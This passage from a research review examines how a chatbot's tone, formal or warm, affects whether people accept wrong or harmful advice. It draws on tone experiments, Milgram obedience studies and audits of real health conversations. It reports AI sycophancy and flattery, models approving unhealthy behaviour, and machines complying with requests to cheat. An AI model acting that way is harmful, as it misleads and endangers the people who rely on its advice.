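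The published measure of discernment is nearly the same for the neutral chatbot (0.79) and the polite one (0.80), on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. But that measure matches a calculation from rates that have the wrong denominators for this purpose. Recalculating from the group averages gives a discernment score (d′) of about 0.40 for the neutral chatbot and 0.77 for the polite one, with thresholds (c) of −1.17 and −0.82 respectively. These rough figures suggest that the polite group was noticeably more discerning as well as less lenient.

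Students rated the two chatbots about equally trustworthy, so trust doesn't explain the difference. They found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot (4.71 against 3.75). Pak and colleagues suggest that polite phrases made students pay more attention, perhaps only because the phrases were unexpected.

Politeness may not explain the result, since the polite answers were also longer and at least one contained a hint of doubt. In the printed example, the researchers asked for an encyclopaedic style in both the neutral false answer and the polite answers, so the experiment did not compare a formal voice with a chatty one. "With respect" is also a formal phrase, so the polite chatbot may have sounded more formal than the neutral one. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that extra formality can make readers more careful.

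### A voice from the health department

The clearest sign that formality can make people careful comes from rural Rajasthan, India. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) studied 61 community health workers, all women, who support mothers and newborns in their villages. The workers looked at mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health information in different voices.

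The neutral chatbot had a picture of a robot and simply stated that babies should get the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis at birth. Another said that 84% of local health workers gave it at birth. A friendlier chatbot attributed the advice to a colleague named Radhika. The most formal one displayed the health department's emblem and began "As per Health Department guidelines".

Workers first compared the chatbots in pairs and said which they preferred. Then each read four conversations and said whether she would follow the advice, which was wrong in about half the cases. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were contested, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic or hospital and her family objects.

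| Voice | Paired comparisons won | Right advice followed (routine) | Right advice followed (contested) | Wrong advice followed (routine) | Wrong advice followed (contested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | 82% | 86% | 56% | 53% |
| What most colleagues do | 59% | 87% | 71% | 57% | 80% |
| A colleague's story | 87% | 75% | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| Health department | 18% | 90% | 89% | 9% | 7% |

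Each percentage for advice followed is based on 11 to 21 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Across routine and contested questions together, the percentages work out to workers following 34 of 36 wrong recommendations from the colleague's story, 18 of 33 from the neutral voice and 2 of 25 from the health department. The gap between the story and the department is far too large to dismiss as luck. Workers also followed 35 of the department's 39 right recommendations, so they had become much better at telling right advice from wrong, not simply more suspicious.

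These workers liked the friendly chatbot best, even though it led them to follow almost all the wrong advice. A company that chose a voice by asking them would have picked it. They said it felt like talking to a colleague, and that they could ask it about embarrassing subjects without feeling judged. Several found the department's chatbot too strict, but one worker said its official style had made her slow down and compare the answer with what she already knew, which was how she caught the mistake.

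The department's chatbot also named an authority and showed its emblem, so we can't conclude that a formal tone protects people. Health workers learn official guidelines in training and may be able to catch a false statement about them. A woman at home who reads that "clinical guidelines" allow her to combine two medicines usually has nothing to compare the claim with, so the same words might reassure her even if they would make a trained worker suspicious.

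The friendly chatbot also differed in more than tone, because it reported what a colleague had done. One worker accepted its false advice that a child who misses a vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this before, but the chatbot said another worker from her own health centre had advised the same, and she thought it might be a recent update. That would have been a sensible inference from a real colleague's advice, but this colleague was invented.

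The neutral voice is therefore the best guide to the effect of an impersonal tone without a named authority or colleague. It offered little protection, since workers followed more than half its wrong advice. Part of the department's advantage may also have come from the length of its answers. Workers complained that they were long and heavy, and may have thought more because they were reading more slowly. But replications of the experiments on hard-to-read print failed, which is a reason not to rely on that explanation.

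### Sounding certain and reading smoothly

The experiment by Park and colleagues came closest to changing only one aspect of tone. Each of the 800 participants read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers changed how certain the AI sounded by swapping a few words. Hedged explanations used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used words such as "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used terms such as "definitely" and "without doubt".

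| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement with the AI's verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the AI sounded confident, but they did not agree with it more or trust it more. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks because the percentages in the table seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. Participants reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on the kind of flaw, and in 15.5% of the sound ones. An average over the flawed explanations alone would be about 58%, well above any figure in the table. Confident wording may therefore have made people more reluctant to report errors of any sort, including ones that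 weren't there, rather than worse at spotting mistakes.

These results matter for moral legitimacy because the AI was judging conduct. In half the cases its verdict contradicted the dataset's label, so it sometimes called unacceptable behaviour acceptable. People were no more likely to agree with the AI when it sounded certain. This is modest evidence against the worry that a confident tone can make a bad act look permissible, though the researchers varied only how certain the AI sounded, not the rest of its register.

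More explicit doubt may have a stronger effect than "perhaps". Yazan and colleagues mention an experiment in which people trusted an AI search engine less, and agreed with it less often, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Professional prose rarely uses "I", so its hedges tend to be less explicit, like those that had little effect on agreement in Park and colleagues' experiment.

There is less direct evidence on fluency. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. They also tended to confuse qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency with one another. This fits the idea that readers take smooth prose as a sign of sound content. But the researchers did not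 compare well-written errors with badly written ones, so the evaluators might have missed the same mistakes in worse prose, perhaps because they were tired.

### What each experiment called neutral

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. The table shows what "neutral" meant in each experiment and which voice gained more acceptance.

| Experiment | The neutral voice | The alternative | What people accepted more |
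|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar, health claims | Less conversational | More conversational | The conversational voice |
| Yazan and colleagues, trivia | Plain facts with links | Praise, emojis and emotional words | The warm voice |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | A sentence and bullet points | The same with praise and emojis, tailored explanations, or both | The neutral voice for opinions, neither for decisions |
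| Pak and colleagues, quiz | No politeness phrases, sometimes encyclopaedic | Politeness phrases in an encyclopaedic style | The neutral voice |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, health advice | A plain statement from a robot | Colleagues' practice, a colleague's story or the health department | Wrong advice: the story most, the department least |
| Park and colleagues, moral verdicts | "Likely", "suggests" | Hedged or confident words | No clear difference in agreement |

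Most of these neutral voices were close to a language model's default style, which users do not find cold, and none was a full professional register. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 in the trivia experiment and 4.49 in the flooding experiment, both above the midpoint, so those experiments compared a fairly friendly assistant with an effusive one.

None of the experiments compared a blunt reply with a professional one, which is the comparison that matters for the seller with the failing brakes. The finding that a warm voice can be riskier than a neutral one does not establish whether a professional voice is riskier than a blunt one. Both could be true, since users might accept too much from a chatbot that sounds like a friend or like an expert.

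The experiments also used different cues to make a chatbot warm. Emojis and "Great question" are easy to add but give the user no information about the answer, and they can look out of place in a discussion of public money. A colleague's experience gives the user a reason to believe the advice. The largest effects in these experiments came from the voices in Rajasthan that named somebody, which fits the older research on source credibility better than it fits a theory about tone. By comparison, the share of people who reported an error was 6.5 percentage points lower with confident wording than with neutral wording.

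The user's uncertainty may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The health workers followed the colleague's story most uncritically on contested questions, and the participants who responded to warmth in Oleksa's experiment were the unsure ones. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that warmth increased acceptance mainly when people were unsure, and they suggest that their own participants had little reason to worry about being wrong because the city was fictional. If this explanation is right, a frightened person with an urgent question would be more susceptible to a warm tone than most experiments suggest. The evidence for it is still weak because it comes partly from small groups and exploratory analyses.

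A more consistent finding is that stated trust is a poor guide to the effect of tone. Polite wording changed which answers students accepted but not how much they said they trusted the chatbot. In the flood experiment, warmth changed opinions without a significant effect on trust. Confident wording changed how often people reported errors without changing trust. A company that asked users whether they trusted its assistant could therefore miss a change in how they responded to its mistakes.

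These experiments rightly kept the advice the same while changing the tone, so they also leave out one way warmth could do harm. Training a model to be warmer may change its advice as well. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim et al., who found that training models to use warm wording can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A friendly assistant might then give people more wrong answers and also make them more likely to accept each one.

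### How dangerous was the advice?

Most wrong answers in these experiments were harmless. A student who believed the wrong architect had designed Hearst Castle lost a mark, and someone who misjudged an elephant's self-awareness lost a few pence. Landrum and colleagues found that people seem to become more suspicious of surprising health advice when the stakes are higher. Results from trivia may therefore overstate how easily tone would lead people into danger. They could also understate it, if fear makes people worse at judging what they read.

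Liao and Sundar used false claims that could kill a patient who acted on them. But their participants chose a question from a list and rated the credibility of the reply, without having to decide on a treatment. Someone who finds a claim about ginger slightly more believable in a chatty style may not even consider refusing chemotherapy.

Wadhwa and colleagues came closest to testing guidance that could injure others. Some of the false advice in their study was to stop encouraging a hospital or clinic birth when the family objected, or to withhold a vaccine that a child had missed. Following it could have harmed mothers and babies, and the participants were health workers who give such advice for a living. The researchers told them at the end of each session that some answers had been deliberately wrong. The conversations were mock-ups with no patient waiting, so workers could say they would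 follow the advice without having to act on it.

Even there, the workers wanted to protect the families, and they followed bad advice because they thought it was good. The experiment tested whether a voice made harmful guidance seem sound, not whether it made a harmful act seem acceptable. Park and colleagues did use moral scenarios, but their participants were judging other people's conduct. None of these experiments had a chatbot advise someone to do something he would plainly recognise as wronging another person.

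## Do people act on such advice, even when it harms others?

Most people in a large British trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice about their own lives, and in another experiment people cheated more after reading advice to cheat. These studies did not vary the register of the advice, so it is much less clear whether a professional register makes people more likely to follow it. The best evidence on wording comes from older research on obedience, in which an experimenter used a few scripted sentences to urge people to hurt a stranger.

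### Four sentences in Milgram's laboratory

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited American adults for what he said was a study of memory and learning. Each volunteer played a teacher who had to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger electric shock for every mistake, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers heard him protest, scream and eventually fall silent. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went to 450 volts.

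When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter said "Please continue". If that failed, he moved on to three other prods, which were more forceful. The psychologist Jerry Burger used the same prods in a 2009 replication, but stopped at 150 volts to spare people distress. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 70% of Burger's volunteers were willing to go beyond that point. But the more a prod resembled an order, the less well it worked, and everyone who heard the last one refused.

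That pattern could have little to do with wording, since only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth. In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided this problem by giving each person only one of the prods. They asked 100 people to help neuroscientists by choosing a negative word, such as "lazy" or "cruel", for each of 30 photographs of groups. This was easy at first, when the photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan, and unpleasant by the end, when it showed a family walking in a park. After every photograph, participants read their prod and clicked to continue or stop.

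| Prod | Continued after hearing it (Burger) | Average photographs reached, out of 30 (Haslam and colleagues) | Reached the last photograph (Haslam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 64% | 21.7 | 24% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 46% | 26.9 | 64% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 10% | 23.0 | 56% |
| "You have no other choice, you must go on" | 0% | 19.5 | 44% |

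People went significantly further after the appeal to the experiment than after either the polite request or the direct order. Haslam and colleagues conclude that people do not naturally obey orders. However, more people reached the last photograph after the order than after "Please continue", so the order was not the least effective prod on every measure. The evidence that giving a reason helps is stronger than the evidence that an order backfires. The task was also far milder than giving somebody electric shocks.

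The most effective prod sounds rather like a professional register because it attributes the demand to an experiment rather than a person. "It is absolutely essential that you continue" is just as impersonal but gives no reason. If impersonal wording were enough, the two prods should have worked equally well. The prod that gave a reason did better on both measures, but with 25 people per prod the difference was not significant, so the experiment cannot show whether people responded to the impersonal wording or to the scientific purpose.

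The study also cannot separate the effect of appealing to science from the effect of giving any justification. When 25 other people classified the prods, those they most often called a reference to science were also those they most often called a justification. A reason unrelated to science, such as "Your team is relying on you to continue", might have worked just as well.

### Did people believe in the science?

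Haslam and Reicher propose that Milgram's volunteers showed "engaged followership", meaning they kept giving shocks because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and thought continuing was right, despite their doubts. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) argues that obedience varied across versions of the experiment depending on whether the set-up led volunteers to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. For example, obedience fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and to 20% when the person in charge had no academic affiliation.

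Some experiments support this explanation. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with the photographs, but told some people it would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. A banner on each page showed either a brain or two people talking. People went further for neuroscience in two experiments, but not in a third, run in late 2020. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had made social science seem more important. In *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority*, people gave as many as 12 doses of a toxic chemical to a robotic fish they thought was alive. Those whom the researchers had put in a pro-science frame of mind gave more doses.

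These results extend the finding that a sentence about the brain makes a bad explanation more satisfying, because here scientific trappings also affected what people did. But the researchers varied the prestige of the cause, not the style of the instructions.

The explanations Milgram's volunteers gave at the time fit the theory less well. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded immediately after the sessions, including 46 with people who had continued to the end. Jarrett (2017) reports in *Most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that about 72% of those 46 said at least once that the learner had not really come to harm, and just under 60% said they had been following instructions. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher reply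 that the interviews support their theory, because people who trust an experimenter not to let them do serious harm are showing faith in him as a scientist. That is possible, but it stretches the theory from commitment to a cause to trust in whoever runs the project.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 136 recorded sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. For each shock, the volunteer was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and give the correct answer. Obedient volunteers left out or spoiled at least one step 48.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused. They often read the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. People committed to a study of memory would presumably have tried to keep it valid,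 although stress could also explain the mistakes.

In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar used real, mildly painful shocks and told participants so. Seventy people took turns as giver and receiver, and the giver heard a recorded order before each decision, either "Give a shock" or "Don't give a shock". People who identified more strongly with the experimenter refused to give shocks about as often as those who identified less. Le and Caspar list several earlier studies that also did not find a link between identification and obedience. Their own experiment is a weak test because they chose a sample size suited to detecting a very large difference.

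Commitment to science therefore seems to explain some of the obedience in such experiments, but probably not most of it.

### "Please continue"

In *Please continue*, Kaposi also studied how the experimenter talked, using tapes of 140 sessions. The experimenter said "Please continue" nearly as often as the other three prods combined, and it almost always worked. Volunteers tended to leave at once when he tried to argue with them, and they also left when they thought he was rude.

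In one session, a woman gave a shock of 405 volts and heard no scream. She read out the next question, got no answer, and asked whether the learner was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she announced 420 volts and pressed the lever. Kaposi thinks the phrase was powerful because it did not address people's worries and left no room for questions.

This is the closest obedience research comes to the concern about a professional register, since the woman felt moral unease and the experimenter's bland reply did not acknowledge it. But the experimenter always said "Please continue" first, when resistance was weakest, and used arguments later, on people who may already have decided to stop. The phrase also worked poorly in the experiment with photographs, where nobody heard it from a man in the same room. And an emotionless manner can put pressure on people without making an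 act seem legitimate. After a later restaging, a participant quoted in Scientific American said of the man in charge, "he had no emotion. I was afraid of him."

In Milgram's experiments, the experimenter's words may have mattered less than the situation. *Obedience without orders* argues that participants who finished the experiment without receiving a direct order were still obeying the implicit demands of the system around them. A chatbot user at home can close the window without facing anyone, so a bland reply should put less pressure on her than the experimenter put on Milgram's volunteers.

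The volunteers' trust that someone would have stopped them may be more relevant to chatbots. One told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". When volunteers worried about injury, the experimenter urged them on by saying that the shocks might hurt but would cause "no permanent tissue damage". A user who knows that assistants refuse some dangerous requests might similarly take a calm, technical answer as a sign that her request is safe, though these experiments did not test this.

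### Following a chatbot's advice at home

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI advice discussed here. The researchers recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed any of GPT-4o's advice.

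Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said yes. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies from the chatbot. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of the effect of personal advice than the 75.6%, but neither figure shows how many people would have done the same things anyway. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have said yes to please the researchers.

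People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those with the most severe problems were the least likely, but 62% of them still said they had followed it. The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and combined the ratings into a stakes score. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the score was not clearly related to whether they followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. But the score partly measures effort, and people with serious problems may have had more reason to act on good advice.

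The advice did no lasting good on average. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups had changed by about the same amount. This suggests that people's willingness to follow advice is poor evidence of its value, though it doesn't mean the advice was bad.

These results provide little evidence about dangerous guidance, because only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Participants also made decisions about their own lives, and the researchers did not measure harm to others.

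The trial varied how the chatbot gave advice, but not its register. People were slightly more likely to follow advice when the chatbot had information about them (77.7%, against 73.6% when it had none). Instructing the chatbot to follow safety guidelines or to give concrete, actionable suggestions made no clear difference. In an exploratory analysis, people followed the advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. This may be an effect of friendliness rather than formality, but people who enjoy flattery may also be readier to take advice.

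People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, whereas Landrum and colleagues found that people considered surprising health advice less credible. The two results may be compatible, since people welcome a new idea about a career more readily than being told not to worry about chest pain.

### Advice to cheat

Researchers usually study harmful advice with small sums of money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and reporting a six £3, although the researchers paid only a tenth of the participants for their reports. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a higher average in one group indicates more lying.

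Before reporting, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of it, and the researchers had offered them £3 if a reader followed their advice. The rest came from GPT-J, an early open language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice. Only some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their text.

Advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty compared with no advice, but advice to be honest did not reduce it. The results were the same for human and AI advice, whether or not people were told the source. This is the clearest evidence here that AI advice can change what people do, not just what they think. However, the money came from the researchers, so no other participant lost anything.

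The advice was ordinary prose of 50 to 100 words. Leib and colleagues chose coherent, grammatical texts so that the human and AI versions would be comparable. This allowed a fair test of whether it mattered if the advice came from a human or an AI, but they did not compare formal and chatty versions of the same text.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied people who got a machine to cheat for them. Participants earned between 1 and 6 cents for each of ten die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report them. The researchers measured the share of participants who reported honestly or told the machine to do so.

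| How people reported | What they had to specify | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each result | 95% |
| By writing rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | One of three sets of examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine exactly what to do, because they then feel less dishonest. The dial may exaggerate this effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and a person who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

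The labels on the dial did not explain the result either, since it held when the researchers changed them to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". The result seems to have depended on people being able to get the lie they wanted without stating it explicitly.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a machine to carry out. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. But when an instruction asked for the maximum amount of cheating, about half of the people who received it refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The machines, all models from 2024 or earlier, nearly always complied. Someone using a compliant machine therefore avoids the refusal they might get from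 a person. However, these participants were giving instructions rather than taking advice, so the experiments show how people use an AI to do wrong but don't show how its tone might lead them to do so.

### Changing what people think is right

An assistant might also change a person's principles. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

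In half the dilemmas a harmful act does more good than harm, and in the other half it doesn't. People who reject the act in both cases appear to care about the rule against harm, while those who reject it only when the benefits are small appear to care about results. The researchers used this difference to give each person two separate scores.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later the gaps were still medium-sized, at 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, which included people who had no chatbot, each chatbot again strengthened its own principle. The changes also lasted in the earlier experiment, where a chatbot shifted people's ratings of how immoral an event was.

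Both experiments measured whether people judged an imaginary act appropriate. In the second, participants also said whether they would vote for 11 policies, such as mandatory vaccination. The deontological chatbot appeared to reduce support by making people more concerned about rules, and the utilitarian one had no such effect. None of these answers had consequences, and people who remember what they said about a dilemma two weeks earlier may simply repeat it.

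Lyu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may persuade people on moral questions partly because they seem impersonal, so people do not suspect them of hidden motives. If so, an impersonal register might strengthen the effect. The experiments did not test this, because the two chatbots made different arguments and the researchers did not vary how personal either one sounded. They do show that moral opinions can shift after 20 conversations.

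### Persuasion, excuse and responsibility

Someone who harms others after taking advice may have come to believe that the act is sound or fair. He may instead know it is wrong and use the advice as an excuse, or he may feel that the adviser is responsible for what happens. The table shows what the man selling a car with failing brakes might think in each case, and what researchers could look for.

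| Route to harm | What the seller might think as he keeps quiet | What would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "Buyers should get their own inspection, so this is fair." | Advice changes people's judgements in both directions, and the change lasts |
| Excuse | "It's shabby, but even the assistant said to do it." | Only advice that suits people changes what they do |
| Handing over responsibility | "If he crashes, that's the assistant's fault." | People feel less responsible than when they choose freely |

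The lasting changes towards opposite principles in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues look like persuasion. The die-roll results look more like people using advice as an excuse, since advice to be dishonest worked and advice to be honest did not. The honest advice may instead have failed because most people were going to tell the truth anyway.

The evidence on responsibility comes mainly from obedience research. In Burger's replication, people who said they felt responsible for their actions were the least likely to go beyond 150 volts. Those who expressed concern for the learner needed more prods but were as likely to continue as those who did not. Both Milgram and Burger told volunteers who asked that the experimenter was responsible for any harm. Le and Caspar also found a link between people's sense of responsibility and their refusals. But people may feel more responsible after refusing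 because they made a choice, so these associations do not prove that feeling responsible made them stop.

None of these studies of AI gave people the same advice in two registers, so we can only guess which route a professional register strengthens. The most likely is persuasion, particularly persuading people that the advice is sound. For example, a woman who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together isn't looking for an excuse, so she would follow bad advice only because she believed it.

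There is less reason to think that professional wording gives people a better excuse. People in the die-roll experiment were as willing to cheat on a stranger's advice as on an AI's, which suggests that an excuse need not come from anyone impressive. Professional wording might still help the seller if he has to justify himself to his wife, because "disclosure was not recommended" sounds more respectable than "it told me to keep quiet". Vague wording could help him more, because advice to "present the vehicle to its best advantage" would let him decide to keep quiet without anyone having suggested it, much as the dial let people cheat without asking for a lie. But a blunt adviser could be just as vague by telling him to "play up the good bits".

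A professional register may even make it harder for people to shift responsibility to an adviser, because a sentence like "Disclosure is not recommended" mentions no adviser. Milgram's experimenter, by contrast, was in the room and accepted the blame. In the experiment with the fictional Dr. A.I., however, impersonal wording barely changed how responsible readers held the system. An assistant could instead cite an institution, as in "clinical guidelines recommend", which resembles Milgram's prod that appealed to the experiment. But this wording adds a claim as well as changing the register.

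## What do deployed chatbots and complaints about them show?

Professional language can do harm before any reader sees it, by leading the model to accept a false claim. In a large test, language models accepted false medical claims far more often from hospital notes than from social media posts. Records of real conversations show that chatbots fairly often give risky health advice, and that some users regret acting on what a chatbot told them. In the worst recorded cases, though, the chatbot usually sounded flattering or excited rather than professional.

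### False claims in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used three kinds of text, all containing false claims. Two physicians added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 examples of health misinformation from online forums and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the researchers asked each model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information and counted how often it accepted the false claim instead.

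HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted the false claim 31.7% of the time when prompts were worded neutrally. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media posts. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, warned that a patient who followed it instead of going to an emergency room could die.

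These figures come from different claims, not from the same claim written in formal and casual language. The forum posts repeated common myths, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of them. The false recommendations in the discharge notes were newly invented, and each was surrounded by genuine medical information. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the short clinical scenarios, although physicians had written those too. If clinical wording were enough to fool a model, the scenarios should have fooled it too. The gap between 9% and 46% therefore can't establish the claim by Eyal Klang, another of the researchers, in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that what matters to the models "is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

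In another part of the test, Omar and colleagues did vary the presentation, repeating each claim with prompts built around ten kinds of bad argument. An appeal to popularity, which treats a claim as true because many people believe it, cut acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. Only two arguments raised acceptance overall, one of them an appeal to authority. The other eight either lowered it or made no significant difference, so models generally accepted a claim at least as often with a neutral prompt as with a bad argument. This is better evidence that presentation matters, but an argument adds content as well as changing the tone, and an obviously bad one may lead a model that is already checking for mistakes to reject the claim.

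Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Google's small Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%, and OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible. One model appeared to do very well mainly because it declined to answer in the required format, so its score isn't evidence that it recognised the false claims.

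Mount Sinai mentions nine models in the study, whereas Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20. Companies have since replaced many models of that generation, so the study's percentages may not hold for current assistants.

### From the note to the patient

Suppose a man gives an assistant his discharge note and asks what he should do at home. A false recommendation in the note can hurt him only if the assistant misses the error and repeats the recommendation, and he follows it.

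Omar and colleagues tested only whether models would miss the falsehood, and they made the task easier by telling the models to look for one. An assistant that only has to explain a note may miss more falsehoods. It could easily repeat the recommendation in a professional register, because the note already uses one and assistants tend to write informational prose. If the assistant doesn't say where the recommendation came from, the man may take it as the assistant's own conclusion and think that two sources agree.

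Whether he would follow it is less certain. Experiments that changed only a chatbot's tone had mixed results, and the health workers in Rajasthan rejected nearly all the wrong advice in the health department's official voice. The recommendation also came from the man's own hospital, which gives him good reason to trust it whatever its wording.

### The health advice people receive

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to rate the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm was and whether the answer included safeguards. They called a conversation high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less.

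Between 21% and 26% of the health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was 8–12% for general health information but 40–48% for questions about a particular condition and its care. More than half of the users who asked about health received at least one high-risk answer.

One of the researchers reviewed 128 of the high-risk conversations for problems. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 48% of them, and in 44% it either failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Some of the advice could have harmed people other than the user. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

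Most of these failures concern content, and a missing referral is as dangerous in a chatty answer as in a formal one. The main exception is the quarter of the 128 conversations in which ChatGPT approved of unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these mainly to sycophancy.

Users can also unintentionally contribute to a bad answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of another collection of real health conversations, found that people often leave out relevant facts or ask leading questions that invite the model to agree.

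ChatGPT often had relevant health information about users but did not use it to protect them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini rate the answers in 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with the health information that users had disclosed in earlier chats. Gemini raised its rating to high-risk for about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. Advice about fasting, for example, may be harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. In the high-risk cases they examined, ChatGPT had used what it knew about the person to adapt its tone and content, but had not added warnings or a referral. A user who sees that an answer fits her circumstances might reasonably assume that it is safe for her.

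Newer models were not reliably safer. The share of conversations rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Longer conversations may explain part of the rise, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as high-risk if it contained one bad answer, and they suspect that newer models keep people talking for longer.

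These are ratings by a language model, not diagnoses by doctors, and they do not show whether anyone followed the advice or became ill. The participants were paid online workers, so the rates may not apply to other users. Other research suggests that many people follow a chatbot's personal advice, but nobody has linked these answers to what the users did next.

### Users who deferred and regretted it

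*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence of what people did. The researchers used Anthropic's own models to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how likely each remaining one was to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Where the risk was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying he regretted taking Claude's advice.

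Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

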